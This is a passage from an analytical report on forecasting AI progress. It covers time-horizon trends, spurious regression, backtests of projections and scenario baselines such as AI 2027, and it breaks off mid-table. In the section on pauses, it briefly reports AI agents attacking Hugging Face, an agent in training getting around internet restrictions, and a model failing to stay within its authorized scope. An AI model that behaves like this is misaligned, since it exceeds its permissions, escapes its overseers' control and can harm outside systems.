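The capability of leading models rose by 0.55 a year, so by this formula time horizons grow 7.6x a year. If the trend continues, capability reaches about 4.4 in October 2028. Ho and colleagues estimate a time horizon of 17 weeks at that point, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

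These must be calendar weeks of 168 hours. At a capability of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 calendar weeks but 48 working weeks. The result is very sensitive to rounding, and a capability of 4.5 gives almost 17 calendar weeks. Seventeen calendar weeks equal about 17 of METR's 167-hour working months, so the forecast is much more aggressive than it sounds.

The interval is probably too narrow. Its upper bound is 11.5 times its lower bound, and uncertainty in the 0.55 slope alone would produce a range about that wide. The interval therefore barely accounts for errors in the conversion formula or a change in the trend.

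The conversion also works only for the version of the index it was fitted to. The blog post *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* fitted a similar formula to scores read off an Anthropic chart. It reports an R² above 0.99 and predicts a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. For the next model, Anthropic calculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of 25. This shifted all the scores, so a follow-up post, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, refitted the formula.

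This is still a projection against time, but the earlier split of the yearly 0.55 between algorithms (0.297) and compute (about 0.25) lets us calculate the effect of a slowdown under two different assumptions about algorithms.

| Growth of compute | Horizon doubling time if algorithms improve at the old rate | Horizon doubling time if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 4.1 months | 4.1 months |
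| Halves on a log scale | 5.3 months | 8.2 months |
| Stops | 7.6 months | No growth |

The right-hand column uses Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute. If it doesn't, time horizons would keep doubling every seven or eight months even without any growth in compute.

The two papers also differ on γ. Multiplying 3.69 by the average effect of compute on the index gives a γ of 0.62, compared with 0.454 in Whitfill and colleagues. Using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.44, which is close to the value from Whitfill and colleagues, who used the same models. However, Ho and colleagues distrusted the result for this family.

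### Why two rising lines prove little

The historical correlation between compute and time horizons does not show how much time horizons depend on compute. Both have risen steadily for years, and any two series that rise steadily will be correlated, whether or not one affects the other.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, demonstrated a version of this problem with simulated data. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one on the other. A standard test meant to have a 5% error rate found a "significant" relationship about three-quarters of the time, and 96% of the time with five unrelated explanatory series. When they used step-to-step changes instead of levels, the error rate fell to between 2% and 10%.

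In their example from real data, a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one category of spending had an R² of 0.99, but the same regression on yearly changes had an R² of about zero.

Those simulated random walks had no drift, while AI series have a strong one. Whelan (2011), in the lecture slides *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration*, simulates unrelated series with drift. When one rises by 0.2 a step on average and the other by 0.1, regressing the first on the second gives a slope close to 2, the ratio of the two growth rates. With 500 steps, the average t-statistic was 233, when about 2 is normally enough for significance.

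Whitfill and colleagues multiply future compute growth by the same kind of ratio, past horizon growth divided by past compute growth. The ratio would have the same value even if compute had no effect, so the historical data can't support their causal claim. That claim depends on the two equations and, for the effect of larger training runs, on the Llama and Qwen test.

McCallum argues in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* that spurious regression is not a serious danger in practice, because it leaves an obvious pattern in the errors, with each error close to the one before. A careful researcher would notice the pattern and correct for it, and in McCallum's simulations the correction brings the tests' error rates close to their intended values. With only a dozen frontier models, though, the pattern would be hard to see.

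### Cointegration

Using changes instead of levels avoids most false relationships but discards information about the long run, as the Nobel Prize's *Statistical Methods for Economic Time Series* explains. Economists developed cointegration to keep that information.

A series is stationary if it fluctuates around a fixed level with a fixed spread. *Co-Integration and Error Correction* (Granger and Engle, 1987) defines two series as cointegrated if each becomes stationary only after taking differences, but some weighted combination of their levels is already stationary. The teaching page *Unit Roots and Cointegrated Series* compares them to a man and a dog on a spring-loaded leash. Each wanders unpredictably, but the leash limits the distance between them, whereas two strangers could drift apart indefinitely.

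Granger and Engle found that American consumption and income were cointegrated, while wages and prices were not. For AI, the combination to check would be

gap = log(time horizon) − *c* × log(compute)

Horizons and compute are cointegrated if the gap between them keeps returning to the same level rather than drifting permanently.

To test this, an analyst estimates *c* by regression and checks whether the gap behaves like a random walk. Because the estimated *c* makes the gap look as stable as possible, the test needs a stricter threshold than usual. Whelan notes that, for series with drift, this threshold is the same as in the test of a random walk against a fixed trend. That test needed 60 or 70 data points to have an even chance of detecting a moderately fast return to trend, and METR's frontier series has little more than a dozen.

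A longer series would help, but passing the test still wouldn't show that compute drives capability. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute, so the causation could run the other way. Enthusiastic investors could also be funding both chips and researchers, which would raise compute and capability together. And if both series scatter around fixed trend lines, some value of *c* will always cancel the trends and make the series look linked.

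### Changes in compute that would be informative

To measure the effect of compute, an analyst needs cases where compute varies independently of everything else that improves AI. Model families provide such cases for training runs, because the developer changes the size of the run and keeps the algorithms the same. Including more families, especially recent ones from leading developers, would improve the estimate of γ with little extra work.

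The effect of experimental compute on algorithms is harder to measure. A company could randomly assign compute budgets to similar research teams and compare what they discover. Outsiders would have to look for events that limit some developers' compute but not others', such as a delayed data center or an export rule, and check whether the affected developers' algorithms then improve more slowly. This comparison would understate the effect if developers copy each other's discoveries.

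Changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' salaries are another possible source. Cunningham and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to use these changes was inconclusive. They ask companies to publish their spending on experiments and on running AI for research, and the amount of compute that went into models released since 2024, for which public estimates are poor.

An industry-wide slowdown would also provide evidence, though not quickly. If compute growth halved, the time horizons predicted under the two assumptions in the table would differ by a factor of 1.7 after one year, which is within METR's usual margin of error, and by a factor of 3 after two years.

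## How accurate have trend projections of AI been?

A method can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so projections are best judged by how close they come to later measurements. Only a few years of such comparisons exist for AI, and they include both large overestimates and large underestimates.

### How to run a backtest

In a backtest, an analyst picks a past date, fits a method to the data available then, projects it forward and compares the projection with what happened. She also has to avoid hindsight. If she knows that growth sped up in 2024, she will be tempted to start the fit there, so she should settle on a rule, such as using the latest two years of data, before looking at any results.

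For a quantity that grows by multiples, it makes sense to count errors in doublings:

error = log₂(measured value / projected value)

A projection of 4 hours is one doubling too low if METR measures 8 hours, and so is a projection of 40 hours if METR measures 80.

The usual naive benchmark is a no-change forecast, which carries the latest value forward. A method's relative error is the size of its error divided by the size of the benchmark's error, so a value below 1 means the method beat the benchmark. A no-change forecast is easy to beat when a series grows severalfold a year, so a good backtest also compares the method with forecasts people made on the same date.

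The analyst then repeats the test from several starting dates, because a method can do well from any one date by luck. Errors grow as forecasts extend further ahead, so she scores one-year and three-year forecasts separately. If the method gives prediction intervals, she also counts how often they contain the outcome.

### Projecting February 2026 from February 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. With METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days, the projection for that date is

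60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes, or about 3.2 hours

METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes. The table compares this projection with a no-change forecast and with faster growth rates.

| Doubling time | Available in March 2025? | Projection | Error in doublings | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | 1 hour | 3.6 too low | 1 |
| 207 days (2019–2025) | Yes | 3.2 hours | 1.9 too low | 0.53 |
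| 143 days (2024 models) | Yes | 5.4 hours | 1.2 too low | 0.32 |
| 4 months (METR's suggested speed-up) | Yes | 7.1 hours | 0.7 too low | 0.21 |
| 89 days (since 2024, revised tasks) | No | 14.8 hours | 0.3 too high | 0.09 |

A fit to recent models would have done better than the long-run trend. The 89-day rate comes closest, but METR estimated it in January 2026, partly from models released during the test period, so it doesn't count as a forecast.

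In March 2025 an analyst had little reason to trust the faster rates, because they were based on about half a dozen models and Farmer and Lafond had found that longer histories gave better forecasts for other technologies. A range from the long-run projection to the four-month projection would still have been too low, since METR's measurement was above both.

Measurement error is unlikely to explain the miss. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The whole interval is above 3.2 hours, but it includes both 5.4 and 14.8 hours, so it doesn't show which of the faster rates was best. The interval is wide because METR had few long tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

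The long-run projection was about one doubling too low by late November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, and it fell another 0.8 doublings behind in the next ten weeks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly describes horizons doubling roughly every 3.5 months in 2025 and then making a big but unreliably measured jump in early 2026. Developers' growing use of reinforcement learning probably contributed.

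METR's new task suite accounts for little of the gap between the projection and the measurement. Both the 60-minute and 12-hour measurements come from that suite, and using the suite's long-run doubling time of 196 days raises the projection only to 3.4 hours.

Later starting dates reduce the error but don't remove it. From GPT-5 in August 2025, the projection for February 2026 is 6.6 hours at the 207-day rate and 10 hours at the four-month rate. From Opus 4.5, the projections at the same rates are 6.8 and 8.1 hours. All four are compared with the same measurement, so if METR overestimated Opus 4.6, they all look less accurate than they are.

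Prediction intervals did better than central projections. When recalculated for the release date of Opus 4.6, both 80% intervals from the earlier four-model example include 12 hours, though only narrowly.

### AI 2027's accelerating curve

Forecasters who assumed that growth would accelerate sometimes made the opposite mistake. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. A chart based on a simplified version of its timelines model showed the 80% time horizon growing at an accelerating rate and reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025.

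In August 2025 METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Critics pointed out that this was far below the scenario's curve and that the horizon would have to grow nearly tenfold in under five months to catch up. The scenario's forecasters replied that GPT-5 didn't strongly contradict the full version of their model.

The critics were right about the curve. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80% horizon was still 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026. It rose to 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview. But the long-run trend was far too low over the same period. Starting from GPT-5's 25 minutes, a 207-day doubling time gives about an hour by May 8, a third of the measured value. METR's March 2026 correction, which generally raised 80% horizons, may account for part of that difference.

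In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions from its own AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the developments the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

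The grade is 58% to 66% when averaged by category, but the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project prefers the category figures because seven of the 15 predictions are about compute, which it considers less central than capabilities.

Some of the comparisons also had a faulty starting point. *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. METR later published a trial in which experienced developers worked 19% slower with AI tools, as Sarma and colleagues recount. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project (2026) estimated that AI helped programmers about as much in late 2025 as the project had originally thought it did in early 2025. By that estimate, AI became more useful during the year but remained below the predicted level, so the grade is arguably too harsh.

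AI Futures Project initially estimated that company valuations were growing at 44% of the predicted pace. Within months, a reply on the blog Second Thoughts put valuations about on trend and revenue ahead of the scenario. In a mid-2026 update, AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to about 70–90% of the scenario's.

### Expert forecasts and simple trends

A 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) provides the most direct comparison between trend extrapolation and human judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions with known answers. Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast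 did better than individuals and may have beaten the no-change algorithm, but there was no sign that it beat the trend algorithm.

Those 38 questions also covered topics like nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, so the result may not apply to AI benchmarks.

The participants underestimated AI progress. They had assigned probabilities to possible results on three benchmarks and to possible dates for AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

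Forecasters who followed AI closely were more accurate in a later survey. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Latest value, including o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
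| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The SWE-bench forecast was about 7 points too high, only slightly better than assuming no change from o3's score, which would have been about 9 points too low. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, but still much better than assuming no change. Some forecasters had ignored the existing trend and argued that the test was hard.

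The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting value, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the companies' combined revenue rate at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would give at most $19.2 billion from the corrected starting value, but it grew about 4.8x.

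The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel has also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The test had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

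In spring 2026 the panel forecast what the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. This almost matches METR's long-run trend, a doubling every 207 days, which gives 3.5 hours when extended from the 1.5 hours measured when the survey opened. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's result of 3 hours 6 minutes came before the survey closed.

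In a January 2026 review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that her forecasts for 2025 had been too high on nearly every benchmark and much too low on revenue. Her median forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. A month later, after METR measured Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's suite at the time couldn't reliably measure time horizons as long as either guess, so it can't show which is closer.

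Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, which she reviewed that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, but AI was still far from able to organize a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra relied heavily on two AI models for the scoring. She also noted that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

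### When one input is badly wrong

A model that combines several projections can fail even if most of them are accurate. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model estimated when developers could afford enough compute for transformative AI. In a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander says her projections of developers' spending and FLOP per dollar were close. But the model assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and Alexander puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7x at the assumed rate and 243x at his estimate, a difference of about six doublings.

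The 30% figure came mainly from a study of an older image-recognition task, on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. Algorithms improved much faster on harder tasks. Cotra had said this was the input she was least certain about. A few smaller errors also pushed the forecast in the same direction.

### Few independent tests

Testing forecasts against more benchmarks adds less evidence about their accuracy than it seems to, because a single model can raise the top score on several at once. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%, so a forecaster who failed to anticipate o3 would have been wrong about both.

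Repeated tests on METR's series overlap in a similar way. METR published its first trend in March 2025, so by late 2026 the tests could cover only one full year of forecasting and part of another. Even if three independent forecasts were all too low, that would be weak evidence of bias, because a method equally likely to miss high or low would produce that result one time in eight. Longer tests will also have to account for METR's changes to its tasks.

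Accuracy over a year or two also doesn't show who is right about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risks. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record on artificial general intelligence, because it has not arrived. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

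Forecasts can also affect the quantities they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, but the semiconductor industry then used it to plan research and investment, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If investors pay for data centers because of a projection of AI compute, the projection's later accuracy won't show that the trend would have continued without it. Conversely, governments alarmed by a projection could adopt rules that slow the trend, making the projection too high.

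## How do published AI scenarios use baselines and events?

In trend impact analysis, a forecaster projects a baseline and then adjusts it for a list of events. Few published AI scenarios follow those steps. Some writers begin with a numerical projection, while others write the story first and choose numbers to fit it. Readers then have trouble telling how much of the outcome comes from the events and how much from the underlying growth rate.

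### One compute baseline for the whole story

The AI 2027 scenario combines a story with numerical forecasts in its appendices. The AI Futures Project bases the date of the first big milestone, AI with superhuman coding ability, on METR's time horizons. A separate forecast covers the following year or so, up to superintelligence.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplies the scenario's compute series. It projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow about 2.25x a year, from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100s in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Chips improve by 1.35x a year, which extends a past trend, and production rises by 1.65x. Dean based the production estimate on bottlenecks. Capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory might double every year, but manufacturing also gets harder, which reduces growth by a factor of about 1.2. The leading company's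 share of the stock grows by about 1.5x a year, so its compute grows 3.4x.

Dean also explains which parts of the forecast depend on the story. The estimates of chip production and of who gets the chips are mostly independent of it, so a reader who doubts the story can still use them. The estimates of how the leading company uses its chips depend on the story's assumption that AI automates research in 2027. For example, research experiments take up 4% of the company's compute in 2024 and 35% by the end of 2027.

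The AI Futures Project is less sure about events after April 2027. It runs role-playing exercises that start in that month, the last period in the scenario that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". It reports that every exercise includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of 435 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing capacity in 2030 and lowers it. Yearly growth falls from about 2.2x now to 1.25x by 2031, and capacity rises from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. The slowdown is mainly due to a shortage of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the patterns on advanced chips. The roughly 700 machines expected by 2031 could in theory produce chips for 780–870 GW from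 2026 onward. Five more years of growth at 2.2x would take capacity to more than 1,500 GW, so the current rate can't last that long.

The lower forecast starts from a higher level. Dean expected AI data centers to need about 15 GW in 2025 and 29 GW in 2026. If 30 GW was available at the start of 2026, the build-out was about a year ahead of Dean's projection, though the two estimates may not cover the same facilities.

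Europe 2031 uses this baseline for two endings. In the default scenario, Europe has just over 5% of the world's AI compute in 2031, or almost 21 GW. In the epilogue, an ambitious European policy raises the share to 15%, or about 56 GW. The global total stays the same because chip factories are already running close to capacity, and most of Europe's gain comes from the US share. Since the two endings differ only in who gets the chips, readers can see the policy's intended effect.

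### A different baseline for each scenario

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether the US and China are in an escalating AI rivalry. It discarded the implausible or less relevant of the 512 possible combinations of answers, grouped the rest, and ended up with five scenarios with two endings each. It wrote the numerical projections last, to match the stories.

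One of these series is the compute used in each year's largest training run. It starts from about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 3, which the Centre counts as a 2024 model. Each scenario has its own starting growth rate and rate of slowdown, to reflect limits on power, chips, data and processing time. The last column below is based on the simplest reading of the method, in which each year's growth factor is the previous year's multiplied by the slowdown factor.

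| Scenario | Starting growth per year | Slowdown factor | Growth from 2024 to 2028, before events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5x | 0.7 | 4.6x |
| Big AI | 3x | 0.8 | 21x |
| Diplomacy | 3.25x | 0.85 | 42x |
| Arms Race | 3.25x | 0.875 | 50x |
| Take-off | 3.5x | 0.9 | 80x |

By 2028, compute in Take-off is 17 times as high as in Plateau. The starting growth rates alone would produce a gap of less than 4 times, so most of the gap comes from the slowdown factors.

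The Centre then adds events. A major AI incident slows compute growth in Diplomacy, and an invasion of Taiwan slows it in one ending of Arms Race. In one ending of Take-off, growth speeds up in 2031 and 2032 as AI systems try to consolidate their power.

The second series is the score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research tasks. From 0.75 in 2024, it rises by 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the slower scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones, with a practical maximum of about 1.7. The score for 2025 is 1.21 in the Take-off scenario, while the actual score was 1.13, according to the Epoch AI survey review described earlier. That result is closer to the faster scenarios than to the slower ones.

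The term "baseline" can also cover events. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* opens each story with a list of "baseline assumptions", and the list for Diplomacy includes a widely publicized AI incident that brings governments together.

### Scenarios without a numerical projection

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes AI in 2030 without projecting a series year by year. The office rated six uncertain factors, including capability, security and labor displacement, on five-point scales and combined them into five scenarios. AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerates sharply in Take-Off.

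METR's time horizons were one of many sources for these paths, and the office warns that the scenarios are not a simple extrapolation from any benchmark. It cites both METR's original doubling time of about seven months and a rise in time horizons from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which works out at a doubling every three months. These rates are very different, so it is unclear which trend "continues" in the middle path.

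METR's 2019–2025 trend in the length of tasks AI can complete offers a rough check on the middle path, in which AI systems can complete tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. Extended from Claude Opus 4.6, the trend reaches one-month tasks in spring 2028 at 50% reliability and in early 2030 at 80%. The middle path therefore resembles the long-run trend at 80% reliability, and would be a slowdown from the faster growth since 2024.

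The two slow scenarios reach the same level of capability through different events. In Slow Burn, progress runs into limits on compute, data and current AI designs after 2028. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict disrupts chip supplies. Both include a market correction in 2028. The office leaves out UK government action because officials are meant to test their own policies against the scenarios.

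Officials can also add shocks, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an unexpected event. The Department of Health and Social Care treated advanced AI as a given and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, so its exercise can't show how health policy would fare if AI progress slowed.

| Scenario set | Series projected | Baselines | Events added | Probabilities |
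|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | AI chips worldwide and at the leading company; time horizons | One | Automated coding and AI research; a late fork in the story | Numerical forecasts of milestones in appendices |
| Europe 2031 | Global AI computing capacity in GW | One global total with two sets of regional shares | A change in European policy | None in the compute forecast |
| Centre for Future Generations | Largest training run; RE-Bench score | One per scenario | AI incident, invasion of Taiwan, loss of control and others | Considered, then left out |
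| Government Office for Science | None; capability described in words | Three capability paths for five scenarios | Market correction, supply disruption, automated AI research | Outside the project's scope |

The Centre for Future Generations left probabilities out of its scenarios because it wanted policymakers to consider each path and the decisions leading to it. Sarma and colleagues defend this use of scenarios, noting that defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how AI progress would change under a different investment policy. Scenarios that share a baseline are best for this, because otherwise differences in baseline growth rates would be mixed up with the policy's effect.

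Readers can easily forget how unlikely a detailed scenario is when it leaves out probabilities. If a scenario depends on five independent events that each have a 70% chance, the chance that all five happen is 17%. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the specific goal that the story's AI develops. Any other specific goal would have been unlikely too.

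### What an event can do to a baseline

An event can shift the level of a series, change its slope, impose a ceiling or start a feedback loop. Forecasters need to specify which, because the consequences differ greatly after a few years.

A pause is the simplest case of a level shift. Suppose time horizons double every 89 days, and all progress stops for 14 days and then resumes at the old rate. The series reaches every later value 14 days late, so on any given date

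level with the pause / level without it = 2^(−14/89) ≈ 0.90

The level is about 10% lower from then on, and the slope is unchanged. A 90-day pause would halve the level. If the developer later catches up, for example because it kept receiving new chips during the pause, the loss is temporary.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI companies paused some of their training in August and September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models the company planned to deploy. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

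OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the pause covered other training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

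The two-week pause probably lowered the frontier by less than 10%. It applied to one kind of training at one company, and a frontier series uses the best model from any developer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Even a 10% drop would be well within METR's margin of error. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, two weeks of progress at the recent pace is about 0.6 points.

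OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports an index score of 167 for the model, 17 points above GPT-5's score from 13 months earlier, so the index stayed close to its trend. This is weak evidence about the effect of the pause, because Astra already existed in early August.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI shelved the model's planned October release, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Epoch AI later tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on real work, so any gap this left in the public record was probably short.

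Pauses can also distort the data used for later baselines. For example, part of the 62% rise in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents from September to October may be a recovery from the September pause. A forecaster who extrapolates from September's low figure will overestimate growth.

**An event changes a trend's slope when its effect keeps accumulating.** For example, a two-week pause every quarter would stop progress for 14 of every 91 days, which would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to 105 and reduce yearly growth from 17x to 11x. Similarly, in Dean's compute forecast, a shortage of chip-making capacity after 2027 slows production growth from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x. After three years at the lower rate, yearly production is less than half of what it would have been.

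The baseline already implies some ceilings. In Dean's projection, the leading company's compute grows faster than the world total only because its share of that total keeps rising. If the share reached 20% at the end of 2027 and still grew 1.5x a year, it would reach 100% at the end of 2031, after which the company's compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes the same point about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose compute has been growing faster than the total. Growth at the top companies would slow well before they used every chip, because other buyers would still want some.

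The same event can affect a projection in different ways. An invasion of Taiwan that stopped exports of new chips would reduce the slope of the compute series. If the war also destroyed data centers, the level of the series would drop immediately. A forecaster who lists only "Taiwan conflict" as an event has not specified how it changes the projection.

### Counting the same event twice

A trend fitted to AI data already reflects past breakthroughs, chip shortages and export controls. Adding a breakthrough to the trend therefore counts breakthroughs twice, unless the new one is larger than past ones or breakthroughs are becoming more frequent.

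Suppose an indicator doubled eight times in four years, and two of those doublings came from two breakthroughs. Extending the trend for four more years gives another eight doublings, or 256x, which already includes two more breakthroughs of the same size. If the forecaster also adds those breakthroughs as separate events, the projection rises to ten doublings, or 1,024x, which is four times too high.

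The forecaster can avoid the mistake in two ways. She can keep the fitted trend and add only the difference from the past, so if she expects three breakthroughs instead of two, she adds one doubling. Or she can remove the effect of past breakthroughs from the data, project the remaining six doublings, and then add all the breakthroughs she expects. The second method is more transparent, but she has to estimate how much each past breakthrough contributed, and for AI these estimates are very uncertain.

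The period used to fit a trend determines which events the baseline contains. A trend fitted to models since 2024 includes nearly the full effect of the shift to reasoning models, because most of the data come from the years when it was happening. A trend that starts in 2019 averages that effect over a much longer period. Another breakthrough of that size would add little or nothing to a projection of the 2024 trend, but a forecaster could reasonably add one to a projection of the 2019 trend.

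Double counting can also occur when a baseline already includes the effect of an event. Dean's estimate of chip production is meant to be largely independent of the AI 2027 story, but it includes a small improvement in chip design from AI automation in 2027. This improvement raises the average efficiency of chips made that year from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, and accounts for about 5 million of the 100 million H100-equivalents in the final stock. Anyone who uses the projection as a baseline and adds "AI designs better chips" as an event would count that improvement twice.

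The Centre for Future Generations' slowdown factors already reflect limits on data and power, and it expects lower spending in its Plateau scenario. A reader who used Plateau's compute series to test the effects of a data shortage or an investment slump would count those effects twice.

### When the indicator causes the event

Some events become more likely as the indicator rises. AI research, for example, can only be automated once AI systems are capable enough, and automation then makes them improve faster. A forecaster who gives automation a fixed probability for each year misses this connection. An earthquake in Taiwan, by contrast, could disrupt chip production whether or not AI is advancing quickly.

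In this invented example, AI research becomes automated when an indicator reaches 16 times its starting value, and automation halves the indicator's doubling time. The table compares that rule with a simpler one in which automation happens after 16 months, no matter how fast the indicator has grown.

| Doubling time before automation | Doublings in three years if automation arrives after 16 months | Doublings in three years if automation arrives at 16x |
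|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 | 14 |
| 8 months | 7 | 5 |

With the faster baseline, the indicator reaches 16x after exactly 16 months, so the two rules agree. With the slower baseline, it reaches 16x after 32 months, which leaves only four months of faster growth. In that case, the fixed-date rule gives seven doublings instead of five, so its projection is four times too high.

AI 2027 relies heavily on this kind of feedback. In Dean's figures, AI multiplies the pace of AI research by an average of 4 in the first quarter of 2027, then by 10, 50 and 2,000 in the next three quarters. At 4 times the old pace, one quarter produces a year's worth of research. The whole of 2027 produces about 516 years' worth, 500 of them in the last quarter. Almost all of the scenario's progress therefore depends on the feedback continuing to strengthen until the end of the year.

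In the Government Office for Science's middle scenarios, AI agents also automate a large part of AI research, but shortages of compute and good data reduce the benefit, and progress doesn't take off. In its Take-Off scenario, automated research leads to rapid self-improvement. The event is similar in all three scenarios, but the outcome depends on how strongly each one assumes automated research feeds back into AI progress.

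Forecasters can also double-count the feedback from AI tools into AI research. These tools already help researchers, so recent trends include some of their effect. Forecasters should therefore add only further strengthening of this feedback to a trend fitted to recent data.

Feedback can also slow a trend. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its agents broke into outside systems or got around their restrictions. More capable agents can do more damage this way. If incidents become more frequent as capability rises, pauses may too, and a simulation that gives pauses the same probability every year would then include too few in its fastest runs.

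## How much do scenario outcomes change when the baseline changes?

If an indicator doubles at a constant rate, a forecaster can calculate when it will reach a milestone:

milestone date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(required value / starting value)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7.4. The table uses three of METR's doubling times.

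| Doubling time | One-month horizon | One-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
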